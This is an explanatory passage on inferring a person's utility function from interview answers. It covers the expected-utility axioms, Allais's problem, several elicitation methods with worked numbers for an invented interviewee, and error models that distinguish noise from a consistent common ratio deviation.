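# Inferring a person's utility function from stated preferences and judging the consistent deviations from it

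## What it means to write a utility function for a person

A utility function for a person assigns a number to each outcome so that, of any two outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher number. Economists, psychologists and decision analysts (advisers who help people with hard choices) obtain such functions by asking questions, such as whether the person would rather have a sum of money for certain or a chance of a larger one. They work out the numbers from the answers, then use the numbers to predict or guide the person's other choices.

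A problem arises when a utility function fits most of a person's answers but not all of them. Suppose an interviewee answers a series of questions about money and chance, and one function reproduces nearly all of the answers. The few exceptions deviate in the same direction, with the interviewee choosing a certain option over an uncertain one more readily than the function predicts. Because the deviations are consistent, they don't look like carelessness. The interviewer can overrule these answers, on the ground that the function is a better guide to what the interviewee wants, or trust the answers and change the function.

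### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

A preference, in decision theory, is a comparison. Write A ≽ B when the person finds A at least as good as B. The person strictly prefers A (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent (A ∼ B) when both hold. People compare outcomes, such as receiving $200, and they also compare gambles, which attach probabilities to outcomes. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) is a gamble with a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.3 chance of $300 and a 0.2 chance of $200. To get a gamble's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

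EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose someone's utilities for $100, $200 and $300 are 0, 0.6 and 1. A gamble with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.42. A sure $200 has a utility of 0.6, so a person who maximizes expected utility takes the $200.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences follow this sum if they meet a few conditions, called axioms. In the table, pA + (1−p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

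| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The person can compare any two gambles. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p between 0 and 1 |
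| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0 |

Assuming completeness can cause problems for an interviewer. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, finds completeness compelling when the options are all pension plans, but much less so when they include curing cancer and eradicating poverty. He quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who objected in 1962 that a person may be unable to reach an "honest" decision about a situation he will never face. Respondents to a questionnaire usually give an answer anyway. Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006), in *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice Experiments*, point out that repeating the question does not help much, because someone who picks x half the time and y half the time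 may have no preference or may find x and y almost equally good, and the choices look the same either way. They take up a suggestion to add a response labelled "comparison meaningless", separate from "indifferent".

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts out holding C, will swap C for B, then B for A, and then pay a little to swap A for C. That person now holds C again but has less money, and the same trades can be repeated. A well-known objection to continuity is that many people deny that any chance of winning £10 could make up for a risk of death. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

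Independence is the most disputed axiom. It holds in expected utility because the shared part C adds the same amount, (1−p)EU(C), to both sides of the comparison and so cancels out. Stefánsson uses a version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first choice is between £2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of £2,500. The second is between a 34 in 100 chance of £2,400 and a 33 in 100 chance of £2,500. Anyone who doesn't win gets nothing. Many people take the sure £2,400 in the first choice and the chance of £2,500 in the second. This is a common ratio pattern, in which a person prefers the safer prospect but switches to the riskier one when both winning chances shrink by the same factor (here to 34 per cent of what they were).

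If the outcomes are just sums of money and the person values gambles by expected utility, no utility function fits both answers. Set u(£0) = 0. The first answer implies u(£2,400) > (33/34) × u(£2,500). The second implies 0.33 × u(£2,500) > 0.34 × u(£2,400), and dividing by 0.34 gives (33/34) × u(£2,500) > u(£2,400), the reverse of the first inequality. The interviewer therefore can't remove this deviation by changing the shape of the utility curve, as they sometimes can when the first curve was a poor fit.

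Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom that other lists leave implicit, the reduction of compound lotteries. If two gambles give the same final chances of the same prizes, the person is indifferent between them, however many stages each one has. A gamble that pays £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row is then exactly as good as one that pays £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. Interviewers rely on this axiom whenever they describe a gamble in steps.

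### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u for which

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If u represents the person's preferences, so does u′ = a + bu for any number a and any positive b. The probabilities in a gamble sum to 1, so every expected utility EU becomes a + b × EU, and the order of the options doesn't change. With a = 10 and b = 50, the sure $200 from the earlier example goes from 0.6 to 40 and the gamble from 0.42 to 31, so the $200 is still preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way.

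Other transformations change the preferences that the utilities represent, even when they keep the outcomes in order. For example, squaring the three utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.372, which is higher than the 0.36 for the sure $200, so the squared utilities describe someone who prefers the gamble.

The interviewer can choose any zero and unit for the utility scale, so saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is meaningless, although comparing differences in utility is meaningful. In Stefánsson's example, a person prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of citrus fruit. The utility of a banana is then three quarters of the way from that of citrus fruit to that of an apple, whichever zero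 and unit the interviewer chooses.

The theorem gives conditions under which a person has a utility function, but it is not evidence that any actual person meets them. The axioms also cover every possible gamble over the outcomes, while an interviewer has only a limited set of answers. Even a function that fits those answers perfectly is therefore a conjecture about how the person would answer other questions.

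Theorists also disagree about what the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts psychological realism, on which utility is a real quantity such as strength of desire, with formalism, on which it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky take a third position in their 1988 chapter *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. They call it a "Platonic myth" that the utilities lie deep down in a person and the analyst has only to uncover them. On their account, analyst and client build the function piece by piece, and the client revises answers along the way to make them consistent. This is their conviction rather than an experimental result, but it affects how to interpret stray answers. A stray answer is a bad reading of the person's utility function only if that function existed before the interview. If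 the interview produced the function, someone has to argue for trusting it over the answer.

### Predicting, judging and advising

How serious a deviation is depends on what the utility function is for, and Bell and colleagues distinguish three uses. A descriptive model describes how people actually choose and is judged by how well it matches observed choices. A normative model describes how an ideally rational person would choose and is judged by whether it is acceptable as an ideal. Prescriptive analysis aims to help real people, with their anxieties and limited attention, and is judged by whether they decide better with it. Some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms.

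Someone who wants to predict the interviewee's next choice should count answers that don't fit the utility function as evidence against it. A theorist who treats expected utility as a standard of rationality has a problem only if a fully rational person could also give those answers, since people often fall short of standards. An adviser has to work with the interviewee to address those answers.

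Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, compares his axioms with logic. Logic is a crude theory of what people believe, because people make slips, and its main value is as a check on one's own beliefs. Savage likewise wants his axioms chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He calls flagrant departures from them mistakes, and later treated his own answers to Allais's problem as a mistake. But he also imagines a reader who rarely errs in logic and who breaks the axioms because they offend his personal taste. Savage admits that he could not really refute this person and could only describe his own experience. When he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels much the same discomfort as when he catches himself in a contradiction, and he finds it easy to reverse one of the three preferences.

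Bell and colleagues illustrate the prescriptive use with a hypothetical Ms Jones, who must choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 20 die later in the first year, 32 die between the first year and the fifth, and 38 live longer. For treatment B, the figures are 0, 21, 53 and 26. The adviser asks her to picture 100 balls in an urn, each marked with one outcome for A and one for B, and arranges the marks so that the two outcomes are identical on 78 balls. By independence, she can ignore those balls. On the other 22, the outcomes for A are 10 deaths during treatment and 12 survivals beyond the fifth year, while those for B are 1 death later in the first year and 21 deaths between the first year and the fifth.

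Next the adviser makes A slightly worse and B slightly better. A becomes an even chance of death in treatment or survival past five years, and B becomes certain death between the first year and the fifth. Ms Jones would choose A even after these changes, so she should prefer A in the original problem.

But she might ask whether she will find out how the other treatment would have turned out for her. If knowing would hurt, the comparison on 22 balls may have left out something she cares about. Bell and colleagues leave this problem to the adviser without offering a rule.

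### Four sources of a deviation

Suppose the invented interviewee gives the popular answers to Allais's problem, choosing the sure £2,400 in the first question and the 33% chance of £2,500 in the second. These answers could have at least four explanations.

One explanation is response noise, meaning that a person's answers to the same question vary in no fixed direction. The prospects are close in value, so the interviewee may have wavered and once chosen the one they value less. If noise were the only cause, the reverse pair of answers should also turn up when the interviewer asks similar questions.

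The deviation may also be a procedural effect, meaning that it was caused by how the question was put rather than what it was about. The lung cancer figures come from an experiment on this by Barbara McNeil and her colleagues, who put the choice to 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Some read how many of 100 people live through each stage, and others read how many die. The information was the same, but 61 per cent preferred treatment B when they read about deaths, against 37 per cent when they read about survival. Each person saw only one version, so these percentages show a shift in the group but not which individuals would have switched.

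The interviewee may instead have made a mistake, meaning a deviation they would correct once they understood it. They may have thought "33 in 34" was a much worse chance than it is, or not noticed that the second choice is the first with both chances scaled down.

The remaining possibility is that the function left out a preference. Winning nothing after turning down a certain £2,400 may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. Stefánsson describes the proposal to write the first outcome as "£0 + disappointment". The two choices then no longer share a losing outcome, and the conflict with independence disappears. Other philosophers, Stefánsson among them, think a person may rationally hold the Allais preferences and that some alternative to expected utility captures them better. An interviewee who understands which axiom their answers break, and still keeps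 those answers, commits an intentional violation.

A deviation can have more than one source. McNeil and her colleagues also gave some people both versions of the treatment question and asked about the inconsistencies in their answers. Most were inclined to change an answer, which makes the wording effect look like a mistake as well, but they weren't sure which answer to change.

### Asking people and watching them

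The answers the interviewer has collected so far are stated preferences. Many economists would rather use revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices with real consequences. They are traditionally wary of claims about attitudes that can't be restated as claims about choice, and some, following Paul Samuelson's work from 1938 on, have wanted to define preference as a tendency to choose.

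Savage imagines a man about to break two eggs, one brown and one white, and asks how we could find out which he thinks is more likely to be good. We could ask him, or we could offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good and see which he picks. Savage prefers the offer in principle, because a state of mind that shows only in what someone says matters little to a theory of action.

Real choices are expensive to stage, though, and making one can prevent us from observing another. Savage imagines a man who is hot and would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can't observe whether he would have chosen the shower over the beer, because any further offer comes after he already has his swim. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three, a random draw picks two, and he gets whichever of the two he ranked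 higher. Savage notes that this works only if the man's preferences given any particular draw are the same as his preferences without one. Independence requires nearly the same thing, so an experimenter who uses such a draw to study violations of independence is assuming something close to the point in dispute.

Hougaard and colleagues observe that stated-preference experiments often have no real consequences for the people taking part, so researchers can assume very little in advance about how respondents will behave. Some may have no settled view and answer to avoid disappointing the experimenter. Answers can also change as people learn or tire, and the order of the options can influence them.

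An interviewer can ask about outcomes that nobody could ethically impose, such as lung cancer, and can ask the same question twice. An interviewer can also ask why the person gave an answer and whether they stand by it, which a record of choices alone doesn't show. Savage recommends a middle course, asking the person what he would do in a given situation rather than how he feels about it. He regards this as a compromise between economy and rigour for a theory of observed behaviour, but as just the right method for people checking their own decisions for consistency.

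## From interview answers to a fitted function

Few people can write down their own utilities. In 2009 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, invited others to post their utility functions. According to a later post there, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, "basically no-one had any idea". That post ends with its author's own attempt, a sum of valued things such as other people's lives, happiness and freedom of choice. The author admits that it contains no numbers.

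An interviewer could ask the person to rate every outcome from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, object that even a person who maximizes expected utility need not give ratings that work in an expected-utility calculation. The ratings put the outcomes in order, but they could still reverse a preference, as the squared utilities did in the earlier $200 example. Interviewers therefore usually ask for comparisons between gambles and calculate the utilities from the answers.

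### Certainty equivalents by repeated halving

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The interviewer offers a choice between the gamble and a sure amount, and varies the amount until the person has no preference. If the gamble yields x with probability p and z otherwise, and the person settles on c, then expected utility gives

u(c) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(z).

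In the halving version, every gamble is 50:50. The interviewer gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The person's first answer is the amount with a utility of 0.5, and the next two answers are the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

For the invented interviewee, outcomes range from $0 to $1,000, with u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1. Her answers are as follows.

| 50:50 gamble | Her certainty equivalent | Calculation | Utility |
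| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 or $1,000 | $400 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 | u(400) = 0.50 |
| $0 or $400 | $160 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.50 | u(160) = 0.25 |
| $400 or $1,000 | $685 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 | u(685) = 0.75 |

The first gamble pays $500 on average, but she would swap it for $400. Someone who values gambles below their average payoff is risk averse. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person has a concave utility curve, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

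Three points don't settle what happens between them, so the interviewer chooses a type of curve. Her first two answers suggest one, because $400 is 40% of $1,000 and $160 is 40% of $400. If a person values an even chance of any prize at the same fraction of the prize, a power function fits: u(x) = (x/1,000)^a. Setting u(400) = 0.50 gives a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 = 0.756. The $160 answer gives 0.756 again, and the $685 answer gives 0.760. The fitted function is

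u(x) = (x/1,000)^0.756.

The fitted power function reproduces all three certainty equivalents to within $2. An exponential curve, the other common choice, fits worse. If the interviewer sets it to give $400 for the first gamble, it gives about $184 for the second and $663 for the third. Gabriel Cramer suggested a power function in 1728, when he wrote that the utility of a gain might be proportional to its square root, an exponent of 0.5. A person with that utility function would value the first gamble at only $250.

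The three answers also imply a fourth. A 50:50 gamble on $160 or $685 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.50, so she should value it at $400. This check doesn't depend on the choice of a power curve, because it uses only the utilities in the table. If she said $350, redrawing the curve between the points wouldn't remove the inconsistency. Either one of the four answers is inaccurate, or she doesn't value these gambles by expected utility. A similar check uses a 25% chance of $1,000, which should be worth $160 to her, the same as the even chance of $400. Wakker and Deneffe note that the two amounts must be equal for a perfect expected-utility maximizer but may differ in general.

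The method assumes that the person treats a 50% chance as 50%. If she treats it as 45%, then her $400 answer means u(400) = 0.45, and the whole curve is wrong. Later questions are also built from earlier answers, so an error in the $400 answer carries into the next two questions.

### Probability equivalents

The interviewer can instead hold the amounts fixed and vary the chance. The person compares a sure outcome y with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and the interviewer adjusts p until the two are equally good. This is the probability equivalent, and doctors and health economists know the procedure as the standard gamble. Since the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0,

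u(y) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The probability an interviewee gives is the utility of the sure amount. If the invented interviewee's choices match her fitted function, she will find a sure $250 as good as a 35% chance of $1,000, a sure $400 as good as a 50% chance, and a sure $500 as good as a 59% chance.

No question in this method depends on an earlier answer. The outcomes also don't need to come in fine steps, as they must when the person has to name an amount. For example, an interviewer can ask what chance of full recovery, with immediate death as the alternative, is as good as living with a damaged leg, even though the damage can't be varied in small steps like money. However, the method makes a stronger assumption about how people treat probabilities. It requires the person to take every probability they name at face value, whereas halving requires this for only one probability.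 In practice, the two methods often give different curves for the same person.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe wanted a method that works even when people misjudge or distort probabilities. In their trade-off method, the person compares two gambles on the same event, such as a coin toss, rather than a gamble and a sure thing.

The interviewer picks two reference amounts, r and a larger amount R, and a starting amount x₀. One gamble pays x₀ on heads and R on tails. The other pays only r on tails, and the person names the amount on heads, x₁, that makes up for this. The interviewer then puts x₁ in the place of x₀ and asks again, which gives x₂, and carries on until the amounts cover the range of interest. If p is the probability of heads, the first answer means

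p × u(x₁) + (1 − p) × u(r) = p × u(x₀) + (1 − p) × u(R),

and therefore

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(R) − u(r)).

The right-hand side is the same in every question, so each step from one amount to the next adds the same utility. After four steps, the interviewer can assign utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to x₀ through x₄ without knowing p.

If the interviewer uses references of $0 and $100 and starts at $200, the invented interviewee first compares a gamble that pays $200 on heads and $100 on tails with one that pays some larger amount on heads and nothing on tails. If she follows her fitted function, she will name $370, and in later questions $562, $772 and $997. The gaps between these amounts grow from $170 to $225, though each adds the same utility, because her utility function is concave. If she thinks heads is less likely than tails, she will name larger amounts, but they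 will still be equally spaced in utility.

The method only requires that she give heads the same weight in every question. Some theories let an outcome's weight depend on whether it is the better or the worse result of the gamble. The method still works under these theories if both reference amounts lie below all the others, as $0 and $100 do here, or both lie above. The drawback is that the person usually has to answer a few more questions, each involving two gambles instead of one.

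Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 people, a mix of economics students, psychology students and medical residents. Each imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. The usual operation gave 5 more years of life if the person had the first disease and 6 if they had the second. The new one gave only 2 years for the first disease, and the person filled in how many years it would have to give for the second to make the two operations equally good. The average answers over four rounds were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps widen, so later years added less utility than earlier ones. Wakker and Deneffe didn't give exact probabilities for the two diseases, because they wanted to test the method under difficult conditions.

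Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of the 54 people from the analysis. One said he couldn't answer the questions, three left some blank, and five gave answers that implied preferring less of a good thing to more. For the other four, no lifespan was long enough to balance the last comparison. Those four gave the highest answers, so leaving them out lowers the averages, as Wakker and Deneffe point out.

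Discarding people doesn't help an adviser who has only one client. Wakker and Deneffe suggest measuring the same steps again with different references. In the invented case, the interviewer could raise the smaller payment on tails from nothing to $50, then ask what larger payment on tails would make $200 on heads as good as $370 on heads with $50 on tails. Her function implies $185. The same pair, $50 and $185, should also balance the step from $370 to $562 and each later step. If it doesn't, the adviser points out the conflict and asks the client to resolve it.

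### Oil operators and managers

Wakker and Deneffe describe an early series of such interviews, published in 1957 by the philosopher Donald Davidson and his colleagues. Davidson's group first found events that each person treated as even chances, then used them to locate six amounts of money equally spaced in utility. In all but one of the questions, the person compared two gambles. The experimenters also ran extensive cross-checks.

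C. Jackson Grayson applied the method to independent oil and gas operators, who took financial risks for a living. His 1958 Harvard dissertation examined their drilling decisions, and the research became a book in 1960, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society. Operators sometimes decided on "hunches, rumors, waves of optimism", according to a passage quoted in Novel Investor's *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*. Ralph Swalm followed in 1966 with utility functions for business managers.

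Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, read data points off the published graphs for ten of Grayson's oil operators and thirteen of Swalm's managers. They added seven cases from other studies and fitted separate curves above and below the point where the shape of each person's utility function seemed to change. This point was usually zero gain, but for four of the oil operators it was a loss.

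The most common shape in the 30 cases was concave for gains and convex for losses. People with this curve avoid risk when they stand to gain, but would rather gamble on a large loss than accept a smaller one for certain. The curve was also usually much steeper for losses than for gains, with a median slope ratio of about 4.8. Ten of Swalm's thirteen managers had the concave-convex shape, but only one of the eight oil operators whose curves Fishburn and Kochenberger could classify for both gains and losses did. The loss curves are also based on very few answers, never more than five for an oil operator and in two cases only one.

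One of Swalm's managers gave two answers about losses that together assign a higher utility to the larger loss, so no increasing curve passes through both points. Fishburn and Kochenberger fitted a flat line halfway between the two, which makes him indifferent to how much he loses. That is hard to believe of a manager, and a slip in one of his answers seems likelier, but they were working from a published graph and couldn't ask him again. Green, another researcher in their sample, published only smooth curves without the underlying answers, so readers can't tell whether any of his interviewees gave answers that didn't fit.

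Managers in the same firm can have very different utility curves. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) cites Swalm's results and a 1968 study by Spetzler as evidence, and notes that one manager may therefore reject an investment that others would accept. Each manager may be consistent, so an apparent deviation in the company's decisions needn't reflect a deviation in any manager's preferences. The same article reports that, for oil exploration, Walls and colleagues (1995) recommended interviewing the decision maker for a single number, the risk tolerance, which sets the curvature of an exponential utility function. Their rule of thumb is that risk tolerance equals a quarter of the exploration unit's annual budget.

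### Outcomes with several attributes

Most decisions involve more than money. A car has a price, a range, a running cost and a level of emissions, and nobody can answer questions about every combination. The interviewer can measure each attribute separately and add up the results only if the person's preferences have the right structure. The interviewer can test three conditions on that structure, which have "independence" in their names but are different from the independence axiom.

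| Condition | What it requires | How to test it with cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferential independence | Trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. | Ask whether 500 km more range is worth €3,000, first for two clean cars and then for two dirty ones. |
| Utility independence | Preferences between gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. | Ask for the certainty equivalent of a 50:50 gamble on a range of 200 or 1,300 km, first for a cheap car and then for an expensive one. |
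| Additive independence | Only the chances of each attribute's levels matter, not how the levels combine. | Offer a 50:50 gamble on a cheap long-range car or an expensive short-range one, and another on a cheap short-range car or an expensive long-range one. The person should be indifferent. |

If additive independence holds, the utility function is a weighted sum,

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

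where each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights kᵢ sum to 1. Many people would fail the last test in the table. Someone who dreads paying a high price for a car that can't reach the next city will prefer the second gamble, because it rules that outcome out. If utility independence still holds in both directions, two attributes call for an extra term:

u(x₁, x₂) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x₁)u₂(x₂).

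When the answers fail this test, the interviewer changes the function rather than treating the failure as the person's error, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require price and range to contribute separately to utility.

To find the weights, the interviewer can use probability equivalents. Consider a gamble that gives either the best level of every attribute or the worst level of every attribute. The weight kᵢ is the probability of the best outcome that makes this gamble as good as having attribute i at its best and the rest at their worst. For choices without risk, the interviewer can use trade-off questions. Suppose prices run from €24,000 to €35,000 and ranges from 200 to 1,300 km, and a hypothetical buyer has already rated a price of €27,000 at 0.8 on the price scale. She says that a €27,000 car with the shortest range is as good as a €35,000 car with the longest, other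 things being equal. Then 0.8 × k(price) = k(range). If two more questions put running cost at 0.5 and emissions at 0.2 of the price weight, the four weights add up to 2.5 times the price weight. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.40 for price, 0.32 for range, 0.20 for running cost and 0.08 for emissions.

These weights depend on the ranges of values in the question. If the cheapest car on offer cost €27,000 instead of €24,000, price and driving range would have equal weights, even though the buyer's tastes hadn't changed. If a person says only that price matters more to them than driving range, the interviewer can't infer anything about the weights.

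### Inferring a function from whole choices

The interviewer can also let people choose between complete options and then search for a function that reproduces their choices. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando did this with 128 potential car buyers in Portugal in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*. Each person answered 14 questions, picking the best of three cars described by price, range, running cost and emissions. Picking one car over two others counts as two preferences, so each person supplied 28.

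Dias and colleagues assumed an additive function and didn't test the independence condition behind it. For each preference of a over b they required

v(a) − v(b) + z ≥ 0.001,

where v is the value of a car and z is an error of zero or more. A computer then chose the value functions and weights that made the total error as small as possible. If the total is zero, the function reproduces every choice.

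Four of the questions included a car that was worse than another in some respect and better in none. Eight people picked such a car at least once, and Dias and colleagues excluded them because they judged that these people had probably answered at random or misread the attributes. Of the other 120, only 43 had a total error of zero. Another 40 had a total error of exactly 0.002, which comes from choosing a over b in one question and b over a in another. Each choice creates a requirement, and adding the two requirements gives a combined error of at least 0.002. The computer reaches this minimum by giving the two cars nearly the same value.

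The errors are small, as Dias and colleagues say, but their size doesn't show how seriously a person has contradicted themselves. A flat contradiction adds 0.002 to the error whether the person was wavering between two similar cars or had a reason for switching. Many of these buyers may have had a reason. About 15% of them preferred a €27,000 car to a €24,000 car in one question and reversed this in another. In the first question the third car was much more expensive than either, and in the second the €27,000 car was the most expensive of the three. Most of the other contradictions were also consistent with a reluctance to pick the most expensive car on the list. An additive function can't represent this reluctance, since it gives each car a value that doesn't depend on the other cars in the question. Only nine people had errors that couldn't be reduced to simple contradictions of this kind.

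A perfect fit doesn't identify a unique function either. For one buyer, Dias and colleagues show two functions that reproduce all 14 choices. One gives range and emissions no weight, while the other gives some weight to all four attributes. To choose among equally good functions, they added a second step that makes the flattest part of any value curve as steep as possible without increasing the error. Across all 120 people, this cut the average gap between the largest and smallest weight from 0.59 to 0.33.

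After the 14 questions, each buyer also went through a conventional interview, with three halving questions for each attribute, which ask for the level midway in value between two others, and three trade-off questions for the weights. The buyers saw how the resulting function ranked six realistic vehicles and could change the ranking if they disagreed. Dias and colleagues took each buyer's final ranking as a good approximation to their real preferences. The function inferred from the 14 choices reproduced the full ranking for only three buyers, with or without the second step, although the second step more than halved the average error.

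Some of this mismatch may be due to learning, since the conventional interview always came second and made the buyers think harder. To save time, Dias and colleagues let people amend the final ranking, but they say that an analyst with more time could have reviewed all the answers from the beginning. They cite a 1990 study by Ralph Keeney and colleagues that did this over two days, in which the final results often differed from the intuitive values participants gave at the start. A function fitted to someone's first answers may therefore be based on answers the person would soon withdraw.

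## Telling a consistent deviation from noise

The invented interviewee's fitted function is u(x) = (x/1,000)^0.756. The interviewer now asks her two more questions, whose answers the function should also predict. In each, she gets nothing if she doesn't win.

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty question | $400 for sure | 45% chance of $1,000 | Safer |
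| Scaled-down question | 20% chance of $400 | 9% chance of $1,000 | Riskier |

The scaled-down question divides both winning chances by five, so her answers form a common ratio pattern. As in Allais's problem, no utility function fits both answers. With u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, taking the $400 implies u(400) > 0.45, but taking the 9% chance implies 0.20 × u(400) < 0.09, so u(400) < 0.45.

Her fitted function has u(400) = 0.50, so it predicts that she will choose the safer option in both questions. In the certainty question, the safer option's expected utility is higher by 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. In the scaled-down question, the difference is only 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, so she might well answer differently if the interviewer asked again.

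### Asking the same question again

People often give different answers when asked the same question again. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of gambles, each pair 11 times, with at least two other choices between repeats. One randomly drawn choice counted for real money. On the 12 pairs built to test expected utility, students picked the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases. Every student changed an answer at least once.

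To estimate noise from repeated answers, the interviewer needs an error model. In the simplest one, the person has the same probability s of slipping, or picking the option they like less, on every question. Two answers to the same question agree if the person slips both times or neither time, which has a probability of s² + (1 − s)². If 80% of repeated answers agree, s is about 11%.

A constant chance of a slip is hard to believe, because it makes people as likely to err when one option is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point to a long line of experiments in psychology and neuroscience in which people make more errors on closer comparisons. The logit model has this property. It adds a random error to the expected utility of each option, and the person picks whichever total is higher. If d is the difference in expected utility between A and B, then

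P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ)).

The scale σ measures the size of the errors. The person is equally likely to pick either option when d is zero, and picks A almost every time when d is much larger than σ. Suppose the interviewee takes the $400 in 8 of 11 repeats of the certainty question. Then d/σ = ln(8/3) = 0.98, and since d is 0.05, σ is about 0.05.

This calculation takes the utility function as given, although it too was estimated from noisy answers. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate the curve and the scale together by searching for the combination that makes the person's whole set of choices most probable. The curve can take any shape as long as it rises, never gets steeper and never exceeds a set slope. They tried the method on a simulated decision-maker.

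The method can hide a consistent deviation because it assumes that the person maximizes expected utility apart from random errors. It has to treat a real departure as error or adjust the utility curve to fit it. If the interviewee took the $400 every time and the 9% chance every time, the best logit fit to those two questions would still predict that she chooses the $400 about 88% of the time and the 9% chance about 40%. The interviewer would have to notice that her choices were far more consistent than the fitted model predicts.

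### How noise can imitate the pattern

With σ = 0.05, the interviewee's function gives d/σ = 1 in the certainty question and 0.2 in the scaled-down one. She therefore picks the safer option 73% of the time in the first and 55% in the second. If the errors in the two questions are independent, the common ratio pattern appears in about 33% of pairs (0.73 × 0.45). The reverse pattern, with the riskier option first and the safer one second, appears in about 15% (0.27 × 0.55).

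This simulated version of her has no common ratio preference. She prefers the safer option in both questions but sometimes chooses the other by mistake. The asymmetry arises because scaling down the chances divides the difference between the options by five but leaves the noise in her judgment as large as before, so she makes most of her mistakes in the scaled-down question.

A consistent deviation recurs in the same direction across similar questions, but this kind of noise can do so too. In 30 similar pairs, the interviewer would expect it to produce about ten common ratio patterns and only four or five reversals. When the chances are scaled down by a factor of five, however, this noise can't produce the common ratio pattern in more than about 35% of pairs, whatever the value of σ or the utility of the $400.

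The result depends on where the errors enter the model. The table compares three models, each set to give her a 73% chance of taking the $400.

| Error model | Safer option, certainty question | Safer option, scaled-down question | Common ratio pattern | Reverse pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant chance of a slip | 73% | 73% | 20% | 20% |
| Logit error added to each gamble | 73% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
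| Utilities that vary from one answer to the next | 73% | 73% | 20% | 20% |

In the last model, called random expected utility, the person's utilities for $400 and $1,000 fluctuate, but at any moment she values gambles by expected utility. Dividing both chances by five doesn't change which gamble she prefers at that moment, because the factor cancels whatever her utilities are. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prefer this model as the noisy version of expected utility. They object that if an independent error is added to the value of each gamble, the person's preferences at any given moment almost never satisfy the independence axiom.

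They also object that added errors can make someone pick a plainly worse option. With σ = 0.05, the interviewee would choose a 9% chance of $1,000 over a 10% chance of $1,000 about 45% of the time, which seems far too often. Only eight of the 128 car buyers in Dias and colleagues' study ever picked a plainly worse car. But people do err more on close comparisons, as the logit model implies, so an interviewer can't dismiss the model either.

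### Asking for amounts instead of choices

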